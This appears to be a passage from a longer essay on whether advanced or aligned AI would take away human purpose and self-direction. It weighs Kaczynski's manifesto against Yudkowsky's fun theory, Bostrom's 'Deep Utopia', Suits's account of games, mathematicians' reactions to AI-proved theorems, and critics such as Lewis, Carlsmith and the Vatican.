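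FC was no happier with the milder scenario in paragraph 176, in which machines do most of the important work and people shine each other's shoes, drive each other around in taxis and wait on each other's tables. FC called this "pointless busy-work" and expected many people to turn to drugs, crime or cults.

The shepherds in Kaczynski's paragraph 174 take away self-direction as well as purpose. They choose how children grow up and impose treatment on anyone who complains. That control would justify the comparison with domestic animals even if everyone had useful work. A fairer test of whether ease removes purpose is to imagine that people run their own lives but machines do everything better. Several writers who want advanced AI have imagined this, and some of them concede a good deal to Kaczynski.

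### Yudkowsky's fun theory

Between December 2008 and January 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on what he called *fun theory*, which asks what would make a very long life in a technologically advanced world worth living. He argued that if a future without challenge would be empty, as the critics said, then whoever designs the future should make sure it contains challenges.

In the essay "High Challenge", Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. He pointed out that people already pay for games that take effort, and that hardly anyone would buy one they could win by pressing one button. He concluded that people want better challenges rather than none. He also preferred challenges with lasting consequences to ones that stop mattering when the player switches off the machine.

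Yudkowsky thought that a good life required learning new things as well as effort. He quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, a man who lives inside a computer and has made himself love carving table legs. Peer has carved more than 160,000 of them. He has a purpose, since he cares about each leg and it gets carved only if he carves it. But Yudkowsky objected that Peer had stopped learning long ago. FC would have had a similar objection, since Peer has done to himself what the shepherds do to their subjects.

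### The Culture and its unneeded humans

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks set a series of books in the Culture, a rich and peaceful society about 11,000 years old. Its people choose how they look, release drugs from glands in their own brains, and live in perfect health for around 400 years. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the large ships and cities. In *Amputation of Destiny*, one of the fun theory essays, Yudkowsky called Banks's utopia the one to beat and explained why it would not satisfy him.

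Banks himself had written that the Culture could meet every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". Its people dealt with this by intervening in less advanced civilisations to do good. Yudkowsky answered that the Minds could do this work better and faster, so the humans had no real role. He also thought that relieving suffering could not give life a lasting meaning, because people who succeeded would eventually have no suffering left to relieve.

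Yudkowsky compared the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan fight the White Witch, but Aslan gathers the army before they arrive and defeats her himself. Yudkowsky thought the story would make more sense if the children had led the army, and he thought the Culture's people had the same problem with the Minds.

Yudkowsky expected other transhumanists to be furious, and in the essay he had an imaginary reader complain that talk of "loss of meaning" is "typical bioconservative neo-Luddite propaganda". He called this argument invalid, because the sun can be shining even if the world's greatest fool says it is. Joy had defended his interest in Kaczynski's passage in much the same way.

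Yudkowsky then asked readers to suppose they could have the same health, wealth and freedom with or without the Minds around. He argued that anyone who would rather live without them has admitted that being outclassed is a loss, even if it is one worth accepting. He imagined a reader objecting that nobody could have the Culture's wealth without the Minds, and he proposed starting with a superintelligence that was not conscious. People could then become more intelligent at a comfortable pace and decide later what other minds to create. In general, he wanted designers either to keep superior minds off the humans' "playing field" or to give human-level minds different emotions, so that being outclassed would not bother them.

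Making the machine unconscious would avoid accidentally creating a new kind of person, but it would do little to preserve human purpose. The navigation app that made the taxi driver's knowledge of the streets worthless was not conscious either. Whether the machine holds back matters more, and Yudkowsky discussed how it might do so in a later essay, "Free to Optimize".

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on *Amputation of Destiny*, is that if people could grow into Minds, at least one of the six billion then alive would want to do it immediately, leaving everyone else overshadowed again. Preventing this would mean limiting that person's intelligence because others were not ready for it.

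Yudkowsky's proposal to give minds different emotions is uncomfortably close to paragraph 174, where the shepherds engineer people who no longer need the power process. He suggested it for minds that do not exist yet, so nobody alive would be forced to give up a need they wanted to keep. A critic could still say that the new minds would be domesticated from birth.

### Bostrom's shallow and deep redundancy

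Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would do if everything went well. He distinguished two degrees of uselessness. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid jobs, but people still have practical reasons to do other things, such as exercising to stay healthy, studying to learn, shopping to find things they like and bringing up their children. In *deep redundancy*, technology removes most of these reasons too. A drug provides the benefits of exercise, a device puts knowledge directly into the brain, and software chooses presents and furniture better than people could themselves.

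Most public discussion of AI and meaning is about jobs, so it deals only with shallow redundancy. Retired people and the rich already live with something like shallow redundancy, many of them happily. Deep redundancy would be new, and it would affect even the focal practices that Borgmann recommended. A woman who runs to protect her heart would have no reason to continue once a pill protected it better, unless she enjoyed running.

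Bostrom offered five lines of defence for a good life under these conditions:

- pleasure;
- rich experience, such as the appreciation of beauty or the understanding of deep truths;
- activities that people do for their own sake;
- artificial purposes, which people set themselves or give each other;
- purposes that come from culture and from ties to other people.

The last of these is the most useful against Kaczynski, because it covers goals that are neither artificial nor achievable by machines. Suppose a man promised his dying grandfather that he would look after the garden. A machine could look after it better, but it could not keep the promise for him. A girl who wants her father at her school play would not accept a more attentive robot in his place. In both cases, only a particular person can achieve the goal, because somebody cares who does it.

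FC overlooks this in its contempt for people who serve one another. A customer who wants a handmade bowl needs a potter, however good the factory's bowls are. But such purposes last only as long as other people want a person rather than a machine. If most customers stopped caring who made the bowl, or the girl came to prefer the robot's company, the potter and the father could not restore their purposes by trying harder.

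Bostrom also expected people to be able to redesign their own feelings, so that nobody need ever be bored. But he thought a life could still be monotonous even if the person living it felt fascinated. FC likewise granted that the engineered people might be happy, but thought a life also needed freedom and the power process. Bostrom thought that pleasure, rich experience and chosen activities could together make a life extremely good, even if it had less purpose than lives do now.

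### Suits on games and shortcuts

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already discussed artificial purposes in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue featuring the idle grasshopper from Aesop's fable. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this because they make the game possible.

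Suits then imagined a Utopia in which machines supply everything, including knowledge. One inhabitant is bored and decides to build a house himself, although he could have one at once. Another wants to make scientific discoveries, even though computers already hold the answers. Suits argued that both would be playing games. The scientist would be like someone who enjoys crosswords and refuses to look up the solution.

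Games give people purpose, and they would still do so even under deep redundancy. A golfer can care intensely about a round, and however good machines become, the result depends on the golfer, because a ball that a machine drops into the hole does not count.

Kaczynski would have called golf a surrogate activity, but his test and Suits's definition divide activities differently. Suits's definition depends on whether people would refuse an easier way of reaching a goal. Suppose neither a mountaineer nor a vaccine researcher would miss their work if they were busy hunting for food. Kaczynski would call both pursuits surrogate activities. But only the mountaineer is playing a game by Suits's definition, because the mountaineer would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, while the researcher, if she cares about patients, would accept a finished vaccine.

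AI would offer nearly everyone a shortcut to the results they now work for. People who already refuse shortcuts could carry on much as before. People who wanted the result for its own sake would get it sooner, but the work they had built their lives around would no longer have a point. They could take up games, and many would enjoy them, but games would not make those who had worked in medicine useful to patients.

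Suits had doubts of his own. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people vanish when they discover that their lives have been nothing but games. The Grasshopper fears that most people find life worth living only if they believe they are doing something useful. If that is true, a chosen obstacle gives real purpose only to people who can accept that it was chosen.

### Danaher and Amodei on life after paid work

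In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a philosopher of law and technology at the University of Galway, argued that societies should speed up the withdrawal from work because paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. In his view, employers control too much of workers' lives, insecure contracts are replacing stable jobs, pay is unfair, and work takes over people's free time.

Danaher was more worried about automation outside work. He thought that if machines also made the discoveries and solved the moral problems, they would cut the link between what people do and the good that results. People could try to stay useful by merging with machines, much as Yudkowsky hoped they would grow into Minds, but Danaher thought this would probably keep them competing for work. He preferred what he called a *virtual utopia*, in which people withdraw, with or without headsets, to pursuits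 where survival is not at stake. He drew on Suits to argue that people could still develop skill, form friendships and achieve things in games.

The evidence about unemployment is mixed. Long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, but Rohingya refugees benefited more from a job than from cash. People may adjust to a world without paid work if nobody expects them to work, but neither study shows what happens when nobody has a job.

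In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay about how AI could go well, Amodei argued that a task is not meaningless just because an AI could do it better. He wrote that "most people are not the best in the world at anything" and that this does not seem to bother them much. He described spending days on video games or cycling up mountains without minding that others were far better. He thought that meaning came mostly from relationships, and that people who wanted achievement could still spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they take up research or found a company. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated that purpose does not require being the best, but put more weight on the difficulty of separating people's sense of worth from the economic value they produce. He wrote that societies would have to do this and acknowledged that they might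 handle it badly.

Amodei is right that people can find purpose in work without being the best at it, but that doesn't show they can find it without being needed. An average nurse isn't the best in the world, but her patients need her because the best nurses are busy elsewhere. If an AI could do her job better, her patients would no longer need her, because developers could make enough copies for everyone.

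Economists' standard reply, which Amodei mentioned in passing, is that people can still contribute through *comparative advantage*, by doing whatever they are least bad at while machines do the rest. A commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* made this case for the Culture's humans, and another answered with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, while a human can make one widget or one gadget. The human should make widgets, since a Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes and the human gives up only one. But if the human uses as many resources as a Mind, replacing the human with a second Mind would roughly double their combined output, from 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets to 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do only while there are too few machines to do everything and replacing a person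 with another machine would cost too much.

### The mathematicians' grief

Mathematicians tested Amodei's claim about research sooner than he may have expected. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. On 6 October it released hundreds of papers with proofs of long-standing conjectures. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how prime numbers are distributed.

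A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Any theorem he did prove would be only for enjoyment or edification, his own or someone else's. Suits had described science in Utopia in nearly the same way.

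Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximate answer is very hard to compute. OpenAI's October release contained a proof of it. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Mathocalypse* that their nine-year-old son teased her that a robot had solved the problem of her whole career. Her messages that night were mostly about the mathematics. She found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction alien, and she still suspected that a more natural proof existed. She could also imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could check. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November three computer scientists used an OpenAI model to settle another problem she had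 spent about two years on.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, took it harder. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) quotes him as saying after the October release, "They have annihilated my field of research." He had cried that night and woken his daughter. He had expected a few of his favourite problems to be on the list, but it included every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public.

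Kaczynski could have cited those tears as evidence that curiosity does not drive scientists, since someone who only wanted the answer should have been delighted to get it. The tears do show that mathematicians cared about more than having the answers. But they also count against his view that scientists could have cared just as much about some other pursuit, because people who could switch so easily would have little reason to grieve over particular problems.

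Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, told Thompson that he had also cared about being part of a conversation more than two thousand years old, and that he mourned his place in it. Archimedes once wrote to a colleague that later discoverers would add to the theorems he had found, and Strogatz felt that the letter was addressed to people like him. A game cannot easily replace that conversation, because Strogatz wanted to add something that later mathematicians would use.

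Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that he woke up every morning excited about his field's future. But he also described a doctoral student who had been stuck on one step of a proof until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt. The student then wondered what the point of it all was.

These reactions are not a fair sample, since people with strong feelings are the most likely to publish them within days. They also mix distress over lost purpose with other grievances. Many mathematicians were angry at how OpenAI had behaved, and younger ones feared for their jobs. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 people at Berkeley that they might be entering a profession that would not exist. His audience responded with anger and frustration,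 according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). But Duminil-Copin wept even though his career was secure, so for at least some people it matters a great deal that an AI can do their research better.

### Whether understanding is enough

Chess players can keep playing after machines surpass them because every game is new, but once somebody has proved a theorem, the question is settled for everyone. Suits's scientist could ignore the answer, but a mathematician who did so would find it hard to believe that anyone was waiting for her proof.

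Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered reassurance in a talk at Harvard a few days before the Riemann proof. "Mathematics is infinite," he said, so there would always be a frontier to explore (FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*). That is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to make a discovery if machines reach each new problem first.

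A better reason for hope is that many mathematicians want understanding, which a proof may not give them. Calegari (2026) writes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that he has wanted since he was 15 to know what the number ζ(3) is. This number is the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 and so on, whose denominators are the cubes of the whole numbers. Roger Apéry proved in the 1970s that no fraction equals it. The proof has inspired Calegari for over thirty years, less for its conclusion than for its hints of a deeper theory that nobody has worked out. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of computer code. Software confirmed it within a day, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

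Nobody can understand something for someone else. A woman who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true has a goal that depends on her own effort, even if a machine explains it to her. Of the technologies in *Deep Utopia*, only the device that puts knowledge into the brain would take that goal away.

However, private understanding would not make mathematicians useful again. Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) proposes a public role for them, which is to digest new results, put them in their most natural form and connect them to the rest of the subject. He considers acceptance by the community a slow and human process. This role depends partly on AI being worse at explaining mathematics, which may change. Tao said at Harvard that AI still could not write a good textbook. But *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) points out that when he explained one AI-generated counterexample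 on his blog, he disclosed that the explanation reported ideas he had obtained from an AI.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, has said that he will not use AI and will "die on that hill". He is a prominent member of the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members agree not to publish AI-generated work. Some joined out of concern for mathematics and others for the planet or humanity, so their refusal is partly a protest. Tao, by contrast, uses AI for most of his coding and literature searches but does the mathematics himself. He advises students to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose.

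Both men have accepted a less efficient method so they can keep doing something they value, much as Suits's golfer does. Kahn (2026), in *The future of the human mathematician*, describes what they are protecting as the fun of sitting with a stack of paper, day after day, until the pieces of a problem start to fit.

Hampshire (2026), an aspiring mathematician, had rejected this consolation in July in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*. Universities pay people to prove theorems, he wrote, and nobody will pay them to do it slowly for fun. His objection is about money, and employers could answer it by changing what they pay for. Calegari wants universities to hire people who go back and explore the paths AI skipped. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose judging candidates by their talks, discussions and mentoring as well as their papers. Such jobs would give mathematicians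 an income and students who need them, but only if universities still believed that human understanding was worth the cost.

Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, suggest that the problem may lie partly in how mathematicians think about their work. If they cannot separate its worth from producing results and proving their own ability, AI may only have exposed the problem. Amodei's advice is similar, and a mathematician who could make that separation would have less to lose from AI.

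But this advice is hard to follow. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) remembers fellow students who could understand the ideas in their courses but needed much longer than the best students. Almost all of them eventually gave up on research, and he expects every mathematician will now learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. If Amodei were right that people hardly mind being outclassed, more of those students might have carried on. They found something else to do, at a time when plenty of other work still needed people.

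## Whether an AI that does what we want would still be a loss

Some mathematicians wept over AI that had worked as intended. The critics of technology and most writers on AI safety disagree about a more general version of this case. In that version, developers build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, elected governments control it under laws the courts enforce, and everyone has a secure share of the wealth it produces.

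If an AI did what we want, most of the dangers that occupy safety researchers would be over. The AI would not kill anyone, deceive its owners or help an elite get rid of everyone else. Ellul would have been wrong about this technology at least, because people would have decided how to use it. People would still depend on the AI, and governments would no longer need their citizens, but the worry there is that the arrangement might fail later. Even if it never failed, critics could still object that people would no longer run their own lives, that they might stop being recognisably human, and that it was a mistake to want so much control.

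### Help that cancels effort

Yudkowsky took up the first complaint in *Free to Optimize*, one of his fun theory essays. He imagined an AI that can predict people accurately and wants a woman to make at least $1,000,000. It foresees that she will earn $999,750, so it hands her $250 and leaves. She works hard and ends up with exactly $1,000,000.

On one view, she earned 99.975% of the money herself and the AI barely helped. On the other, her work made no difference, because if she hadn't worked, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the whole million. Yudkowsky took the second view. He compared this AI with one that gives her $1,000,000 whatever she does. The second AI gives her 4,000 times as much, but every dollar she earns now adds to her total.

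| She earns | Total with a top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat gift of $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If she earns *e*, the top-up leaves her with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000, while the gift leaves her with *e* + $1,000,000. The top-up takes away her financial purpose, unless she can earn more than a million. It also takes away some self-direction, because nothing she decides can change that part of her life.

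Prediction makes the example seem stranger than it is. The AI could pay her the same amount without predicting anything by waiting until the end of the year and then making up the difference, and her work would plainly have changed nothing. Governments have done this without AI. Until Congress changed the rules in 1967, the main American welfare programme for families generally cut benefits by a dollar for every dollar a mother earned.

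Yudkowsky raised a difficulty for his own view. Suppose the generous AI gives her the same $1,000,000 because it wants her total to be exactly $1,999,750. Her effort again makes no difference, because the AI would have given her more if she had earned less. She receives the same money in both cases, so she seems to care about how the AI reached its decision. One reader offered a simpler explanation, that she cares what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. People often care about such things. If a chess player learns that her opponent would have let her win however badly she played, she has lost something, even if every move stays the same.

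Yudkowsky wrote that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind whether he or the AI found the cure. An AI that followed his advice would therefore have to know which goals people want to reach by their own efforts and which they just want reached. That is hard to know when, as with the mathematicians, the same people want both to have the answer and to find it themselves.

### A world with better rules

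The essay describes two ways help can do harm. It can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect what happens to her, or so dependable that she stops trying, as some children with huge trust funds do. Yudkowsky considered having the AI hide its help so that people would keep making an effort, but rejected this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

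He took his solution from the law. He had been surprised to learn that courts follow earlier decisions partly because people need to predict rulings in order to make contracts and plans. He concluded that a judge's role is to provide a predictable setting in which people can improve their own lives. A superintelligence could do the same by giving everyone a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to learn and use, and otherwise leaving them alone. Because people know that gravity has no exceptions, they study it and build wings instead of praying for it to spare an aeroplane.

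Yudkowsky offered this as a minimum that any other solution ought to match, and acknowledged that it might have a terrible flaw he had not seen. One reader pointed out that the rules people want, unlike the law of gravity, would be complicated underneath, because a rule against violence has to distinguish an assault from a boxing match. Enforcing such a rule takes intelligence, the reader argued, so people would still be living under the judgement of an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that human judges also reason in complicated ways, but other people can predict them because they think alike. He accepted that a mind smarter than any human would be harder to predict even in this respect.

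If outcomes depend on what people do, some people will fail, and the AI will have to let them. The flat gift suggests a compromise, in which an AI prevents starvation and early death but leaves careers, friendships and reputations to people's own efforts. Kaczynski would have rejected this, because he wanted people to work for their own security. But his alternative would require some children to go on dying so that parents' efforts to keep their children alive would matter.

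His manifesto suggests a better objection. FC thought people could accept disease stoically because it was nobody's fault. If a climber fell to her death in Yudkowsky's world, somebody would have chosen the rules that let her die, and could have chosen safer ones. Her family might find that much harder to accept than a death that was nobody's fault.

### What people would want if they knew more

Someone would have to decide what the rules should be, and Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a way to do so in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. The *coherent extrapolated volition* of humankind is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up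 further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they agreed.

If people value running their own lives, an AI that followed this plan should limit how much it intervenes in them. Yudkowsky listed liberty and self-reliance among the things he valued in people. More than four years before *Free to Optimize*, he guessed that the AI ought to choose a few understandable rules rather than arrange every detail of people's lives. He left this guess out of the AI's starting instructions because it might be wrong and such rules could be hard to remove later.

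The plan allows for the possibility that Kaczynski was right. Yudkowsky intended the AI to shut itself down, or replace itself with something people preferred, if they would agree on learning more that no machine should carry out their wishes in this way.

However, the AI would work out what people would want without asking them to vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Nobody without the AI's abilities could check whether it had judged this correctly. He acknowledged that such reasoning is dangerous between people, because they are bad at guessing what others really want and too fond of interfering with them for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he wrote, "that settles it". But he thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, since one that obeyed Fred's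 every order might kill him. One was to make the AI much more willing to prevent things than to make them happen.

Fred gets his diamond under this plan but loses the final say. If the AI were under lawful control instead, a parliament could overrule it, even when it was right about what voters would want on reflection. Governments would probably make more mistakes, but people would keep more power to govern themselves collectively.

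### Whether human nature needs protecting

An AI that did what people wanted could also change what they wanted, if they asked it to. In the early 2000s, writers argued about such changes, mostly with genetic engineering and drugs in mind.

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, defended human nature in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He defined it as the behaviour and characteristics that are typical of the species and come from its genes. He thought that equal rights depend on something all people share, which he called Factor X. He identified it with the way abilities such as reason, language and feeling combine into a whole, rather than with any one of them. He feared that if some parents bought better versions of these abilities for their children, those children might not regard other people as their equals. He also disliked the idea that a drug such as Prozac could supply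 the self-esteem that people previously had to earn through effort.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben drew on his own hard training for a marathon in *Enough* (2003) to argue that a runner whose parents had engineered her body could never be sure that her achievement was her own. Her parents would also have made the choice before she could object.

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) is a reply to such critics. He distinguished dignity as the moral status that entitles a person to basic respect from dignity as an admirable quality that people have to different degrees. He thought enhanced people could have both, and that respecting them need not lower anyone else's status. He also argued that being natural is not a good enough reason to keep something, since nature has given people malaria, dementia and a capacity for cruelty. As for engineered children, he argued that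 health, intelligence and self-control open up more ways of living than they close off.

Bostrom's point about nature is sound, and Factor X is too vague to show which changes would destroy it. But he only partly answered Fukuyama's political worry, because the strong may despise the weak even without good reason. A government with a loyal superintelligence could protect unenhanced people, so this worry mostly disappears in a world where AI has gone well.

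McKibben's complaint stands, but he needs to explain why an advantage that parents choose for a child differs from one the child gets by chance. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won seven Olympic medals in the 1960s, inherited a rare mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than his rivals, yet his victories still seem to be his own. The best answer is that nobody designed Mäntyranta to ski, so he did not have to wonder whether he was living out someone else's plan.

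Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher who has worked on AI safety, feared that people would lose their human nature without anyone planning it. He began *Technology will destroy human nature* with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put strands of viral RNA in a dish with everything they needed to copy themselves, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to infect anything, so the shortest and fastest-copying ones took over. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from about 4,500 units to 220. Sotala argued that people still love stories, friendship and art because various constraints have kept human nature much as it is. If technology removed those constraints, competition could favour minds that had discarded all three.

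An aligned superintelligence might prevent that competition, although Sotala expected all such attempts to fail. It would have more trouble with another of his examples, in which a woman having a bad day asks for a change to her brain that will make her feel slightly better all the time. Once she has it, permanent bliss seems less unattractive, and she asks for a little more. She could end up much like the contented captives Kaczynski imagined, though the AI would have done only what she asked.

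Asking her afterwards whether the changes were good would reveal little, because they were designed to make her content. Her opinion beforehand would not be a much better guide, since a ten-year-old would reject much that adults value. Yudkowsky wanted people to take such changes slowly. If the changes were also reversible, people could experience both states and compare them, but that would not protect anyone from a change that removed the wish to go back.

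### The wish to control everything

C. S. Lewis thought the danger lay in choosing other people's values for them, whatever those values are. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He expected it to end with one generation able to decide what all its descendants would value, and he called the few who made these decisions the *conditioners*. He compared a good teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, because teacher and pupil follow the same moral standard, and a conditioner to a poultry-keeper, who shapes the birds for purposes they know nothing about.

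Joe Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* (2024) applies this argument to people who share his concern about AI. He notes that the programmers in Yudkowsky's plan look rather like Lewis's conditioners. Even if the whole world took part, one generation would be deciding for a far larger number of people not yet born. Alignment researchers also try to condition at least one kind of mind, because they want AI systems to have exactly the values they choose.

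Carlsmith saw why an AI's makers could not simply stop shaping its values. An AI has no natural values, so if they do not choose its values carefully, it will end up with whatever haste and the pursuit of profit produce. In the view he was examining, people therefore seem to face a choice between tyranny over the future and disaster.

Lewis thought that only a shared belief in objective moral law could keep rulers from becoming tyrants. Carlsmith is more open to the existence of such a law than many of his colleagues, but thinks Lewis never properly considered that there might not be one. Belief in moral law hasn't been much of a safeguard either, since the inquisitors held it strongly. It may be more useful to ask whether those who receive a set of values can understand the reasons for them and reject them. A child brought up to be honest can do this, but a child whose parents had edited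 her genes to make lying unbearable could not. By this standard, people could build AI systems with good values without becoming conditioners, as long as later generations could still change those systems.

The essay belongs to a series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, in which Carlsmith asks how agents with different values should treat one another. In an earlier essay, he traced the wish for control to a deep mistrust of nature and of intelligence. Anyone who cannot trust nature, competition or clever machines to be good will want people to take charge of everything. Scott Alexander wanted to install a "Gardener over the entire universe" to protect human values. Yudkowsky thought someone might have to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world.

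Carlsmith was uncomfortable that some people who condemn the AI they fear for wanting to take over the universe want to do much the same thing for better reasons. They then object to the AI's goals rather than its ambition. He sympathized with many of their reasons, and noted that curing diseases and defeating the Nazis required power too. He also saw a great difference between accepting power that came with no ethical problems and trying to become a dictator. But he wanted the field to take more seriously the many times people had tried to control too much, such as in planned economies and supposedly perfect cities.

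For critics who object to the drive for mastery itself, successful alignment makes matters worse, because a superintelligence that carried out every human wish would give people the most complete mastery anyone has imagined. But the two camps are closer on this than they seem. *Free to Optimize* proposes that a superintelligence leave people alone most of the time. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industry for everyone, whether or not they agreed, which is as large a decision about other people's future as any conditioner could make.

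### Humanist objections in 2025 and 2026

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, presents science and technology as part of people's work with God to perfect the world, as long as they also care for it. But it criticizes the habit of judging intelligence only by the tasks it can perform. In the Vatican's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, emotions and relationships, and people use it to seek truth and goodness as well as useful results. Paragraph 106, which Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) quotes, warns against ascribing "undue worth" to AI and cites a biblical passage about people who worship what they have made.

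Some of the note depends on what AI cannot do at present, such as exercise moral discernment, and could go out of date. The central argument cannot, because if people's worth never came from their performance, a machine that performs better does not reduce it. A Catholic who accepts this can be calmer than Kaczynski about an aligned superintelligence, and would worry mainly about people treating it as a god. Yudkowsky, who is an atheist, likewise wrote that people would try to pray to anything in the world that resembled a god.

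By 2026 it was hard to separate outside critics from people in the field. When Pope Leo XIV released an encyclical on AI in May, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its presentation (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opposes a "race to replace" people as creators, carers, companions and decision-makers, and calls for AI that empowers its users instead of enfeebling them. Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, and the American Federation of Teachers. Stuart Russell also endorsed it, as did David Krueger and Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

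*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same institute hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September 2026, where Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both called for stronger oversight of AI. Sanders spoke of tens of millions of lost jobs and of racing toward a cliff. A safe AI with widely shared profits would address much of what he described.

Most of the declaration would also permit a superintelligence that people controlled. It would prohibit superintelligence only until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. In a poll published with the declaration, 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted a ban until superintelligence was proven safe. The result doesn't show what they would want after that. But the declaration also says that AI should not supplant family, friendship or faith communities, which even a perfectly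 safe AI could do by being better company.

In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, Conti (2026) opposes AI that imitates people, even if its makers could guarantee its safety. He argues that people have lost their place as the only beings with language, and that this changes their position in the cosmos perhaps more than anything since the rise of agriculture. He expects AI to make society less free and people less virtuous.

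People can lose a special position without losing their freedom or purpose. Copernicus argued that the earth was not the centre of the universe and Darwin that humans were related to apes, and people went on governing themselves. But neither theory gave people humanlike machines to talk to every day, and Conti has a stronger point when he calls this constant conversation an enormous psychological experiment. The evidence from chatbots covers only a few years and mostly adults, so it cannot yet show whether he is right about the results.

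Nonalgorithmic's *Can AI amplify the human life we want to protect?* (2026) discusses the critic Becca Rothfeld's *New Yorker* report from the Assembly. Rothfeld interviewed Owen Yingling, a philosophy student in Chicago, who said that his parents loved what AI could do because they had "already become the person that they are", while his generation had not yet become anyone.

Yingling's remark points to a gap in the idea of an AI that does what people want, which assumes that they already have wants of their own. Adults formed theirs by reading, arguing and making mistakes. A child who talked to an AI from infancy would form hers partly in those conversations, and the AI might later satisfy wants it had helped to create, without ever having to overrule or deceive her. Making it more obedient would not help, since she would be asking for what it had taught her to want.

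Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, thinks an AI can also broaden a person's mind. As a girl, she read in a library in Brčko, Bosnia, because books gave her more to think about. She finds an AI can do the same and answer her objections too. She admits she did that reading before she had an AI.

Parents, teachers and books shape what children want too, and few people consider that a loss in itself. Children can compare the different views they get from these sources, whereas a single AI might bring up a whole generation and leave children without other views to compare. Keeping people and rival AI systems involved in children's upbringing would reduce this danger, even if one AI were the better teacher.

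### Whether AI safety repeats the Unabomber's case

After Kaczynski's death in 2023, the newsletter Pessimists Archive summarised the AI scenarios in his manifesto and wrote that they would sound very familiar to anyone following current concerns. It argued that taking them seriously was dangerous, because halting technology is almost never the answer, and that too much regulation would make a small elite more likely to control powerful AI.

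Two of the arguments are alike, the ones about dependence on machines and about elites who no longer need anyone else. The resemblance is little evidence of whether the arguments are sound. As one reader of the newsletter pointed out, a source that is usually wrong can still be right sometimes.

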